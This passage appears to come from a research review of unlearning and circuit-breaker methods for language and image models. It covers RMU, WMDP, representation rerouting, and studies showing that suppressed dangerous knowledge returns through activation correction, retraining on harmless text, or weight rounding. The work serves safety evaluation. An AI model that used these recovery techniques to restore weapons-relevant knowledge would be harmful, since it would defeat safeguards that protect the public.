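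The headline figures are probably somewhat inflated. Shi and colleagues ran the test under two settings and counted the better result for each combination. When they fixed the procedure in advance and generated new pictures of cats after UCE, a detector found cats in 7 of 48 (about 15%), compared with 76% in the original experiment and none with random features. Some of the recovered pictures had cat fur but no cat. People who looked at a sample were more favourable, judging that 10 of 20 showed both the cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 with random features.

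The steering vector also brings information about the concept from the original model, and it can make a cat appear even when the prompt doesn't mention one. A successful recovery therefore shows that the edited model can still turn this information into a cat, but not how much information it had kept itself. A failed recovery doesn't prove that the concept was removed either, because a simpler steering vector, the average difference between all activations for the two kinds of prompt, brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh and Monet where the selected features had mostly failed.

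*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how likely an edited model still is to draw the erased concept, without retraining the model, searching for an adversarial prompt, or otherwise supplying the concept from outside. Zhu checked the estimates against 1,500 new pictures from each model, using detectors that weren't used to make the estimates. Across 18 combinations of concept and erasure method, models with lower estimates tended to draw the concept less often (rank correlation 0.76). Zhu also used the method to guide a further edit to one model from which churches had been erased, and churches then appeared 3.3 times less often.

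An estimate of this kind is useful because checking a few pictures can easily miss rare failures. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) shows that a prompt that seems safe at first can produce the erased concept from a different random start, even without an attack. If the concept still appears in 1% of pictures, a developer who checks ten has about a 90% chance of seeing none that contain it, but a service that generates a million will produce about 10,000 that do.

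## Language models trained to answer badly on dangerous subjects

Researchers have edited language models, as they have image generators, to produce bad output on a chosen subject. An early attempt trained a model to write generic fiction in place of material from the Harry Potter novels. RMU, the best-known method for dangerous knowledge, scrambles the model's activations so that its answers are gibberish. Both methods change the model's weights.

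### Turning Harry Potter into generic fiction

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama 2 7B, a small chat model from Meta, forget J. K. Rowling's novels, so that it would behave as if it had been trained without them. Their edit took about one hour of GPU time, compared with more than 184,000 for the original training.

Gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted text less probable, gave poor results. Applied to a sentence such as "Hello. My name is Harry", it would mostly damage the model's knowledge of how people introduce themselves. If it made "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model would answer "Hermione" instead. Eldan and Russinovich therefore replaced each word the model was trained to predict with their estimate of what a model that had never seen the Harry Potter books would have written.

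To make these estimates, they trained a second copy of the model further on the novels. This copy continued almost any text in a Harry Potter style, so words that it scored higher than the original model did were probably specific to the books. They lowered the scores of those words:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\max(0,\; v_{\text{further trained}} - v_{\text{original}})$$

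Each $v$ is a list of scores, one for every possible next token, and $\alpha$, which they set to 5, controls the size of the penalty. Suppose the original model scores "Ron" at 8 and "Sarah" at 6 after "His best friends were", while the copy scores them at 9 and 6. The copy's score for "Ron" is 1 higher, so "Ron" drops to $8 - 5 \times 1 = 3$. "Sarah" stays at 6 and becomes the replacement.

The penalty alone was not enough when the original model was almost certain of a name. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions specific to the books, with a generic substitute for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They put the substitutes into the text, recorded what the original model predicted next, and applied the penalty to those predictions. They then fine-tuned the model to make the resulting generic predictions when given the novels'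 unaltered text.

The edited model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and gave him "a talking cat and a dragon" as best friends. On 300 prompts about the books, its familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Its scores on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. The answers were fluent, so a reader who didn't know the novels would have had little reason to doubt them.

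The model still revealed some knowledge. When asked for famous fictional schools, it named Hogwarts but credited it to a series called "Harry Hex". Eldan and Russinovich published the model so others could look for more leaks. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian easily produced correct facts, such as who Dumbledore is. These facts were basic, but they show that the edit had blocked some knowledge in English without removing it.

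A test based only on a model's answers is also easy to pass. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tried simple guardrails around a model instead of changing its weights. In one example counted as successful unlearning, Llama 2 answers a question about Hermione's time-travel device with giggles, a wink and a claim that it has never heard of such a thing.

Eldan and Russinovich warned that their method might not work on textbooks, which mostly contain ideas rather than the distinctive, easily replaced names that fill the novels. Dangerous biology also consists mostly of ideas, so the method might not work there either.

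### A test of dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of dangerous knowledge and a method for lowering a model's score on it. The test, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The paper reports 4,157 questions, while the version described in *ICCU* (2026) has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

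A public test of weapons knowledge could help people who want to build weapons. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about background subjects, neighbouring subjects and separate components of the dangerous knowledge, and experts removed anything too sensitive. They kept 122 sensitive biology questions private to check whether the public ones were a fair substitute. One of their models had similar accuracy on both sets, before and after unlearning.

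The scoring software compares the scores that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and takes the highest as the model's choice. It doesn't use a written answer, so a model that can write only gibberish will still get about 25%, the same as guessing.

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. This inference is reasonable for an ordinary model, but not necessarily for a patched one. They add that a high score doesn't prove a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

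For cybersecurity, 25% is also slightly too low a target. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters judged 20 of 128 sampled questions to be harmless, including one about the command that changes a file's permissions. The model in that study started at 58%. If it lost only the dangerous knowledge, it would have to guess on 108 questions and would still get about 58% of the other 20 right:

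$$\frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.58}{128} \approx 0.30$$

A score well below 30% would suggest that this model had lost harmless knowledge too.

### Pushing the activations off course

Li and colleagues called their method Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. Its forget set contains passages about offensive hacking from GitHub and the biology papers behind the test questions, but not the questions themselves. Its retain set is text from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing texts to retain, but RMU worked better when the forget and retain sets were clearly different. They didn't apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the harm to general ability.

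RMU fine-tunes the model to reduce a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\Big[\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t \in x}\|h(t) - c\,u\|^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\Big[\frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{t \in x}\|h(t) - h_0(t)\|^2\Big]$$

$F$ is the forget set and $R$ the retain set. Each text $x$ has $n_x$ tokens, and $t$ is one of them. $h(t)$ is the vector of activations at one chosen layer when the model being trained reads that token, and $h_0(t)$ is the same vector for a frozen copy of the original model. The vector $u$ has length 1 and a random direction, fixed throughout training. The number $c$ sets the length of the target vector $c\,u$, and $\alpha$ the weight of the second part. As before, the squared double bars mean a sum of squares and $\mathbb{E}$ an average.

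The first part is small when every token of a dangerous text produces nearly the same vector, whatever the text is about, and the second is small when the activations on ordinary text don't change.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, $c = 10$ and $\alpha = 100$, so the target is $(6, 8)$. Before training, a token from a dangerous text produces $(1, -1)$ and a token from an ordinary text produces $(2, 1)$. The loss is

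$$(1-6)^2 + (-1-8)^2 + 100 \times 0 = 106$$

Suppose that training moves the dangerous token's activations to $(5, 7)$ and the ordinary token's only slightly, to $(2.1, 1)$. The loss falls to

$$(5-6)^2 + (7-8)^2 + 100 \times 0.1^2 = 3$$

If the ordinary activations had moved to $(2.5, 1.5)$ instead, the second part alone would be $100 \times (0.5^2 + 0.5^2) = 50$. Training therefore favours changes that affect activations on dangerous text but barely affect those on ordinary text. The dangerous token's vector has also grown from a length of 1.4 to 8.6.

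Li and colleagues tried RMU on three open chat models. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and conversational ability with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the answers. The table gives each score before and after RMU.

| Model | Dangerous biology | Dangerous cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
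| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Scores on the dangerous subjects were slightly above what guessing would give. Guessing on the 1,273 biology questions would score between about 23% and 27% in 95% of cases. RMU still did much better than three earlier methods tested on Zephyr, which left the biology score between 44% and 60% and reduced the MMLU score to between 41% and 51%.

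Scores fell more in subjects close to the forget set than on MMLU as a whole. Zephyr's score fell from 52% to 26% on MMLU's virology questions and from 65% to 45% on computer security. Yi's computer security score fell from 84% to 46%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removed introductory material they wanted to keep.

Users of such a model could encounter this damage when asking innocent questions. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) asked a model edited with RMU how virology relates to other sciences such as medicine. The answer scored 1, while the original model's answers to such questions scored at least 7. The study found similar knowledge gaps after other unlearning methods. One edited model answered a question about recognising edible mushrooms by repeating the word "here".

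### Why the answers turn to gibberish

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) shows typical answers from the edited Zephyr. The model answered a question about influenza with the word "The" followed by blank lines, and a cybersecurity question with "Some, such as as in U, that is to be a after". These answers are obviously broken, unlike the false facts about Harry Potter.

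Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running total of activations, which the next layers read. In the original Zephyr, this total carries information about the question. In the edited version, a dangerous question makes the total much larger after the seventh layer, because the model adds a large vector unrelated to the question. Arditi and Chughtai call this vector "junk". The later layers learned to work with activations of normal size, so they can't process the result properly.

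The size of the vector matters more than its direction. An earlier version of RMU, called CUT, steered the model's activations in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's. Li and colleagues found that CUT worked because it made the activations larger, and that a random direction worked just as well.

The effect also lasts through the whole answer. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), once a dangerous term appears, RMU distorts the activations for every later token. The term stays in the text while the model writes, which probably explains why the model doesn't recover after a few bad words.

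Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give a mathematical account. They assume that RMU has worked so well that every token of a dangerous text produces the activations $c\,u + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small random error. Let $g$ stand for the remaining layers and $W$ for the final matrix, which turns activations into a score for each possible next token. The scores are then approximately

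$$W g(c\,u + \varepsilon) \approx W g(c\,u) + W J \varepsilon$$

where $J$ describes how the output of $g$ responds to small changes in its input. The term $W g(c\,u)$ is the same for every dangerous question, and $W J \varepsilon$ is noise, so neither contains the answer.

In an invented example, a normal model gives its three best candidates for the next word scores of 9, 3 and 2, so the first has a probability of more than 99%. If scrambled activations change the scores to 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, the probabilities become about 37%, 33% and 30%, and a little noise can change which word comes next.

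To test the idea, Dang and colleagues recorded the highest score at each of 30 generated tokens for 3,260 WMDP questions. The edited Zephyr's highest scores were lower than the original's and varied less. This agrees with the theory but doesn't prove the model was less confident, because adding 5 to every candidate's score would raise the highest score without changing any of the probabilities. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) nevertheless includes RMU among its tools for making models uncertain on purpose.

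### How much knowledge lies under the noise

If RMU only masks the knowledge with noise, removing the noise should bring the right answers back. When Arditi and Chughtai removed it from Zephyr's activations, the model wrote coherently about dangerous subjects again and regained about 71% of the points it had lost in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Based on the scores that Li and colleagues published, this would put it at roughly 54% in biology and 35% in cybersecurity, compared with 64% and 44% for the original model.

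Feng, Xu and colleagues found, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, that some tests of unlearning add substantial new information to the model, which could be mistaken for knowledge it had kept. This is unlikely to explain much of the recovery here, because Arditi and Chughtai made the same correction for every question, and one correction can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions. Most of the recovered knowledge must have been in the edited model all along.

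The result is also evidence against the assumption that $\varepsilon$ is only random error. The answers could come back only if the activations still carried information about each question alongside the much larger junk vector.

It is less clear why the test didn't recover the rest of the lost points. Once the junk was removed, the model answered the influenza question fluently but wrongly, denying a fact that the original model had stated. Arditi and Chughtai suspect that RMU rewired parts of the network that had contributed to right answers so that they produced junk instead, which would be closer to removal. Their first experiments on this were inconclusive. Their correction may also have been imperfect, in which case even more of the knowledge was only masked. "Mostly shallow" is a fair description of the biology result, but the test recovered less than half of the loss in cybersecurity.

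RMU holds up better against people who can only send prompts. Li and colleagues searched automatically for text that would make Yi 34B answer one dangerous question in each subject. The search got past the original model's refusals in under 50 steps, but the edited model still produced gibberish after 2,500. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* compared eight unlearning methods and also found RMU robust. Another method, ELM, did worse, and a simple change to the prompt brought accuracy back to 57.3%.

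Dang and colleagues offer a reason for the automated search's failure that would apply even if the model still had the knowledge. The search measures how small changes to the prompt affect the model's output and keeps the ones that help. In an RMU model, the large junk vector is nearly the same whatever the prompt, so the measurements give almost no indication of which changes help. The search's failure is useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but it is poor evidence that the knowledge has been removed.

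Li and colleagues intended RMU for such companies. They reported that simple probes of the activations recovered little, but that further training on the forget set restored the cybersecurity score. They also said RMU would not protect a model whose weights anyone can download. In reply to Arditi and Chughtai, one of RMU's developers wondered whether it should still count as unlearning and suggested that "circuit breaking" might describe it better.

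The gibberish doesn't seem to be a disguised refusal either. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for a refusal mechanism in models edited with six methods, including RMU, and isolated it cleanly in only one model.

### Breaking off a harmful answer

Many models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but once an attacker gets past the refusal, nothing else stops the model from completing the answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) wanted the model to break down at that point, as an electrical circuit breaker cuts the current when something goes wrong. Their main method, representation rerouting, acts on the activations that occur while a model is producing a harmful answer. Unlike unlearning, it does not aim to delete particular facts.

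Let $h$ be the activations of the model being trained and $h_0$ those of the original on the same text. For harmful text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{h \cdot h_0}{\|h\|\,\|h_0\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the original activations are $(3, 4)$ and training turns them to $(4, -3)$, which has the same length of 5, the numerator is $3 \times 4 + 4 \times (-3) = 0$, so the loss is 0. RMU pushes activations towards one fixed, very long vector, while rerouting only trains them to turn away from their original direction, though Zou and colleagues found that they often grew much larger as well.

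For harmless text, the loss is $\|h - h_0\|$, which keeps the activations close to their original values. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts weight to the harmless-text loss until the two are weighted equally.

The method needs to change harmful activations, which a model that usually refuses wouldn't normally produce. Zou and colleagues therefore often used harmful answers without the requests that led to them, which also ties the circuit breaker to the answer rather than to a particular way of asking. For Llama 3 8B, they included ordinary refusals in the harmless text so that the model would keep refusing openly when it could.

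Across tests with no attack and with nine kinds of attack, the average share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. The models' MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1. However, Llama 3's rate of unnecessary refusals to ordinary users rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

The figures for attacks probably make the defence look stronger than it is. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) improved one of the attacks, which then succeeded every time. That attack changes the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which someone typing into a chat window can't do.

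Zou and colleagues describe circuit breaking as removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs, but they measured how often the model produced them, not what knowledge it retained. The training loss gives no reason to expect the underlying facts to disappear, so until someone shows otherwise, the method is best understood as hiding knowledge rather than removing it. This criticism is weaker than it would be for RMU, because circuit breaking achieves its goal if the model never finishes a harmful answer.

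They also suggested that a service could avoid degraded output by detecting when the breaker has tripped, stopping the answer and telling the user that the request was flagged as harmful. In a related experiment, they left the model unchanged and used a detector to monitor its activations, replacing any flagged answer with a refusal. Across five tests on Llama 3, harmful requests succeeded 6.8% of the time with the better detector, compared with 3.1% with rerouting and 32.6% with neither. Visible refusals therefore gave much of the same protection as rerouting without the nonsense output, but the attackers in this comparison didn't know about the detector, so it might do worse in practice.

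### What later methods changed

Some successors make RMU's noise stronger or easier to adjust. Dang and colleagues found that, with $c = 6.5$, RMU worked on Zephyr only when applied between the third and tenth layers. Activations in later layers are already longer than 6.5, and training failed to move them to the target. Their version, Adaptive RMU, sets the target length to a multiple of the original length, usually five times. If a dangerous token's activations originally had length 20, the target length would be 100.

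At the seventh layer, Adaptive RMU lowered Zephyr's biology score to 23.7% and its MMLU score to 55.0%, compared with 28.8% and 56.8% for RMU in the same study. The lower biology score is indistinguishable from guessing, but it doesn't show that Adaptive RMU removes more knowledge. If much of RMU's effect comes from noise, stronger noise would lower the score further even if it left the same knowledge in the model. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) treats RMU, Adaptive RMU and a related method with random steering vectors as one family of methods that work by randomising activations.

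*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) replaced training texts chosen by experts with artificial textbooks, and used them with RMU, ELM and representation rerouting for unlearning dangerous knowledge and Harry Potter. It treats rerouting as an unlearning method, although the inventors of rerouting designed it to interrupt answers. *ICCU* moves back towards open refusal, using rules placed in the model's context.

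Two papers from November 2026 present methods meant to limit the damage to a model's other knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses null-space projection, which restricts edits to directions that have little effect on the knowledge to be kept. On two small models, Zephyr 7B and Phi-1.5, it reports lower scores on dangerous subjects than RMU and slightly higher scores on MMLU. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* uses a model's unsupported or unstable answers to find small parts of the network to change. It reports WMDP scores near guessing and a smaller loss on MMLU than with more aggressive methods.

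These would be improvements for users if they spared subjects such as introductory virology. But both papers' WMDP results again show only a lower score on dangerous questions and a higher score on general ones, and Arditi and Chughtai found a good deal of hidden knowledge in a model that did well on both. Shankar and colleagues likewise consider WMDP and similar tests good at detecting suppression but unable to certify that knowledge has been removed.

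## Retraining unlearned language models to see what comes back

A tester can try only some of the possible wordings of a question, so bad answers from an edited model never rule out that another wording would get a good one. Retraining avoids this problem because each training step shifts the weights in whatever direction makes the right answers more likely. This can bring out hidden knowledge even if the tester doesn't know how the edit hides it. But retraining also teaches the model new information, so a model retrained on Harry Potter may have learned its answers from the new text.

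In early relearning tests, the retraining text could itself supply answers to the test questions. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, examined the model that Eldan and Russinovich had edited to write generic fiction in place of Harry Potter. On Eldan and Russinovich's own measure of familiarity with the books, it scored 77% lower than the original Llama 2. Lynch and colleagues retrained both models on 800 and then 8,000 sentences from the first three novels, about 1% and 10% of the series. After 8,000 sentences, the edited model's familiarity score was nearly as high as the original's had been before any retraining. But Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are, can be answered from those sentences alone.

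The other seven tests involved no retraining:

- In Spanish and Russian, familiarity fell sharply for both models, and the edited one stayed behind.
- Two prompts of a kind that gets round refusals raised its familiarity modestly.
- Putting the first lines of the first book, or a short summary, into the prompt also raised it.
- On trivia with short answers, the edited model did slightly better than the original, and on two-option questions it was only a little worse.
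- Detectors trained on the activations found the answers to easy questions equally well in both models.
- The edit lowered familiarity more than simply instructing the original model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter.
- The edited model had also become less familiar with related subjects, including English mythology and the making of the films.

The trivia result is better evidence than the retraining that the knowledge survived, because nobody had given the model the answers. It also suggests why the original measure was so favourable. A model scores high on familiarity by writing names and terms from the books, which the edit had trained it not to do.

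### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to retrain a model without teaching it the answers to the test. They needed facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the exact years of unconnected events. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the facts at random into five groups of 157.
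2. Unlearn all five groups.
3. Retrain the model on four of the groups, 628 facts in all.
4. Test it on the fifth group, which the retraining never mentioned.

Suppose the original model answers 80% of the four-option questions about the fifth group correctly, and the unlearned model answers 30% correctly. After retraining on the other 628 facts, the unlearned model gets 72%. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help the model work out the year of another, so the retraining can't have taught it the extra answers. They must still have been in the weights after unlearning. If unlearning had removed them, the score would have stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

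Deeb and Roger summarise the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

Both accuracies are for the fifth group. The original model gets the same retraining so that practice with the question format helps both models equally. If the original still scores 80%, the recovery rate in the example is $72/80 = 90\%$. This measure slightly overstates recovery, because a model that guessed every answer would have a recovery rate of $25/80 \approx 31\%$. Counting only points above the 25% expected from guessing gives $(72-25)/(80-25) \approx 85\%$.

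The experiments tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, which scrambles activations; gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set; and training on wrong answers. The facts to be unlearned were the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and dangerous knowledge from a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The results include only edits that lowered the model's accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to keep by at most 5%. The recovery rate was at least 88% in every case.

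Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the historical years until accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the dates it was meant to forget.

They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model invented birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, so the facts had to be in the first half. Then they froze the first half and used gradient difference on the second to hide some people's birthdays but not others'. Accuracy fell to 35% on the hidden birthdays and was 82% on the rest. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the hidden birthdays back up to 83%.

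A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one. If an edit hid each fact in a different part of the network, undoing it for 628 facts might not restore the other 157. The design also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because it is hard to divide a skill into parts where learning one doesn't help with the others.

### Facts added late are easier to remove

Deeb and Roger did find one case that looks like real removal. They fine-tuned a model on random names and birth years, applied unlearning methods to remove them, and ran the same test. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model knew about 98% of the birthdays, as one did in the experiment with frozen layers, a 35% recovery rate would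 mean about 34% accuracy, hardly better than the model that had never seen them.

When they first published the result, it appeared to show recovery. In comments on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, his post about the paper, Roger explained that the first version of the dataset had listed some names twice with different birthdays. A reviewer's question led them to the mistake, and the apparent recovery disappeared once they corrected it. The results for facts learned in the original training didn't change.

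This matters for TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors that many unlearning papers use, because testers also have to fine-tune a model on those facts before unlearning them. Roger thinks such tests probably make unlearning look more reliable than it is. One reader suggested that random birthdays might instead be easier to remove one by one because they have nothing in common. Roger answered that the years of historical events seem nearly as unconnected, yet they came back as readily as the other pretrained facts. The evidence that facts learned late are easier to remove comes from a single dataset.

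Another reader objected that the test might be too harsh. Even if everything about Harry Potter were perfectly removed, the shape of the gap might let the model fill it from its remaining knowledge after a little retraining. Roger replied that an attacker could fill such a gap just as easily. The objection has some force for a novel, where the characters and events are closely connected, but a model can't infer the exact year of an unconnected event from its other knowledge.

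### Harmless text can bring knowledge back

An attacker who wants forgotten material may not have any of it to train on, so Hu and colleagues tested whether loosely related, harmless text would be enough. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small model, unlearn the authors in TOFU. The unlearned model gave the title of one author's book as "Tensor Law". After retraining on questions and answers that mentioned another of the author's books but not this one, it again gave the correct title, *Le Petit Sultan*. In a similar test, an unlearned model produced Hermione Granger's name after retraining on Harry Potter excerpts that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger". Both attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning was light, but less often as it went further.

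Hu and colleagues also tried this with dangerous knowledge. They wrote a small training set from public articles on general background that contained no direct answers to the test questions. GPT-4 graded each model's written answers to 70 WMDP questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr 7B scored 5.92. After LoRA unlearning by gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO (another method that makes the answers to be forgotten less likely), it scored between 1 and 1.67. Retraining on the background text raised all three scores to between 5.08 and 5.2. When gradient ascent had updated the full model without LoRA, retraining raised the score from 1.27 to 6.2.

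Some of this recovery may be new learning, because background reading can help a model answer related questions, whereas knowing the year of one event doesn't help it give the year of another. The amount of recovery also depends on the test used. Models edited with RMU easily relearned to pick the right option in multiple-choice questions, but Hu and colleagues couldn't get them to complete sentences correctly.

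Retraining an unlearned model can bring back text that the retraining data doesn't contain. In a toy experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared several times, then made it unlearn the lists. They then retrained it on the lists cut off after the word "Anthony". As "Anthony" became more likely again, so did "Mark", although "Mark" never followed it in the retraining text. Unlearning had made each name less likely without breaking the link between them. The pair came back in all 100 trials after 17 training steps when it had appeared seven times in the original lists, but never came back when it had appeared only once.

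Hu and colleagues concluded that retraining works better the more closely the text is related to what the model forgot. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the sentences matters more than the subject. Using TOFU again, they had a model unlearn ten authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names by retraining it on either of two sets of questions. The first set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, and it consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. After unlearning by 50 steps of gradient ascent, the second set restored names within a few updates, while the first restored none.

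Yoon and colleagues also re-examined an earlier benchmark that had found the subject of the retraining text to be decisive. Its training sets differed in size, so models retrained on the most relevant sets had also received more training. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for each set and counted the best result during training, most of the relevant sets' advantage disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, retraining on "Lorem ipsum" filler text brought back about as much as retraining on a description of the characters.

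A likely explanation is that unlearning on many questions of the same form teaches the model to stop answering that kind of question, and training on similar questions undoes this. The authors' names must still have been in the weights, since the new questions were about other people. Yoon and colleagues propose rewording the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, which made forgetting faster and recovery harder in their tests. However, their main evidence comes from TOFU, where the facts are added after the model's original training, so it is unclear how much rewording would help with dangerous knowledge learned during that training.

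### Rounding the weights

Rounding a model's weights can undo a patch without any training text, so whatever comes back can't be new learning. Developers often round weights to save memory, which is called quantization. At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart and a patch has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both numbers round to 0.5 and the patch has no effect on that weight. At 8 bits there are 256 values, about 0.006 apart over the same range, so the two numbers stay different.

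*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports one result that fits this explanation. A model fine-tuned on books and then unlearned with NPO scored 2.1 for knowledge of the forgotten books, where lower is better, at full precision and at 8 bits, but 30.3 at 4 bits. With RMU, rounding to 4 bits lowered the score on the forgotten books from 24.4 to 8.2 and the score on the books the model was meant to remember from 59.6 to 25.8, so the model had simply become worse at answering.

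Rounding did not restore the models' dangerous biology knowledge. The NPO model's WMDP score stayed at 28% at every precision, and the RMU model's went from 27% to 26%. A patch that changes the weights more is more likely to survive rounding, which may be why the two tests gave different results, but Fan and colleagues did not establish the cause. Anyone who tests a patch at full precision should still repeat the test on the compressed version that users will get.

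### Does refusal last longer than degraded output?

Three studies have compared refusal with degraded output under retraining. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* makes the most direct comparison, using three modified versions of the same base model, Zephyr 7B. One was trained with DPO, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, in this case a refusal over the correct answer to a dangerous question. The other two, trained with RMU and NPO, gave degraded output.

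NPO is a milder form of gradient ascent. It also makes forgotten answers less likely, but multiplies the strength of each push by

$$\frac{2}{1 + (\pi_0/\pi)^{\beta}}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model gave the answer, $\pi$ is its current probability, and $\beta$ is a small positive number. At first the two probabilities are equal and the multiplier is 1, so the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 0.1$, by the time the answer is a million times less likely, the multiplier has fallen to about 0.4. This helps to prevent the runaway damage that gradient ascent can cause. The answers can still be very poor, and one NPO model that Fan and colleagues tested answered a biology question by repeating "@nate".

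The researchers retrained each model on ten examples from the retain set, which contained none of the tested knowledge. The table shows accuracy on dangerous biology, where the original Zephyr scored 64.4%. The last column shows the share of the lost points that retraining restored.

| Patch | Kind of answer | Before retraining | After ten examples | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Refusal | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |
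| RMU | Degraded output | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | Degraded output | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |

The model trained to refuse (DPO) scored between the two that give degraded output (RMU and NPO), so how a method changes the weights seems to matter more than whether the model refuses or answers badly. The order was the same after retraining on five examples from the forget set, with RMU at 62.4%, DPO at 57.3% and NPO at 47.4%. After retraining on 1,000 examples from the retain set, all three models recovered completely. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* concludes that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, as refusal training does.

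NPO withstood retraining the longest, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%. DPO, which trained the model to refuse, lowered the score the most, to 49.7%, yet withstood less retraining than NPO.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The multiple-choice score doesn't show whether a model still refuses or writes gibberish. The DPO training also made correct answers less likely, as well as encouraging refusals, so it was partly a suppression method itself. A model trained only to imitate refusals might have been easier to restore.

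Fan and colleagues compared how well twelve methods resisted retraining on Llama 3 8B, and found that the ranking depended on the retraining text. They retrained each model for 100 steps on the forget set, and separately for 250 steps on unrelated tasks such as mathematics word problems and judging the tone of sentences. Without special protection, NPO and similar methods generally resisted retraining on the forget set better than RMU, representation rerouting or refusal training with DPO. When the retraining used unrelated tasks, RMU could do better than NPO. Among the refusal methods, DPO was the most resistant to retraining on unrelated tasks, but it had no consistent advantage against the forget set.

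They repeated part of this on a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, using only NPO and RMU. The figures are WMDP accuracy, so lower scores mean that the unlearning lasted through retraining.

| Retraining | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 32% |
| Mathematics problems | 60% | 32% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 70% | 35% |
| Tone of sentences | 53% | 36% |
| Forget set | 69% | 79% |

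The NPO model regained much of its dangerous knowledge after retraining on exercises unrelated to biology. Before retraining, it scored 0% on the mathematics problems, compared with 90% for the RMU model, so NPO had damaged its general ability to write answers. Training on any ordinary task may repair that damage and make the hidden knowledge accessible again.

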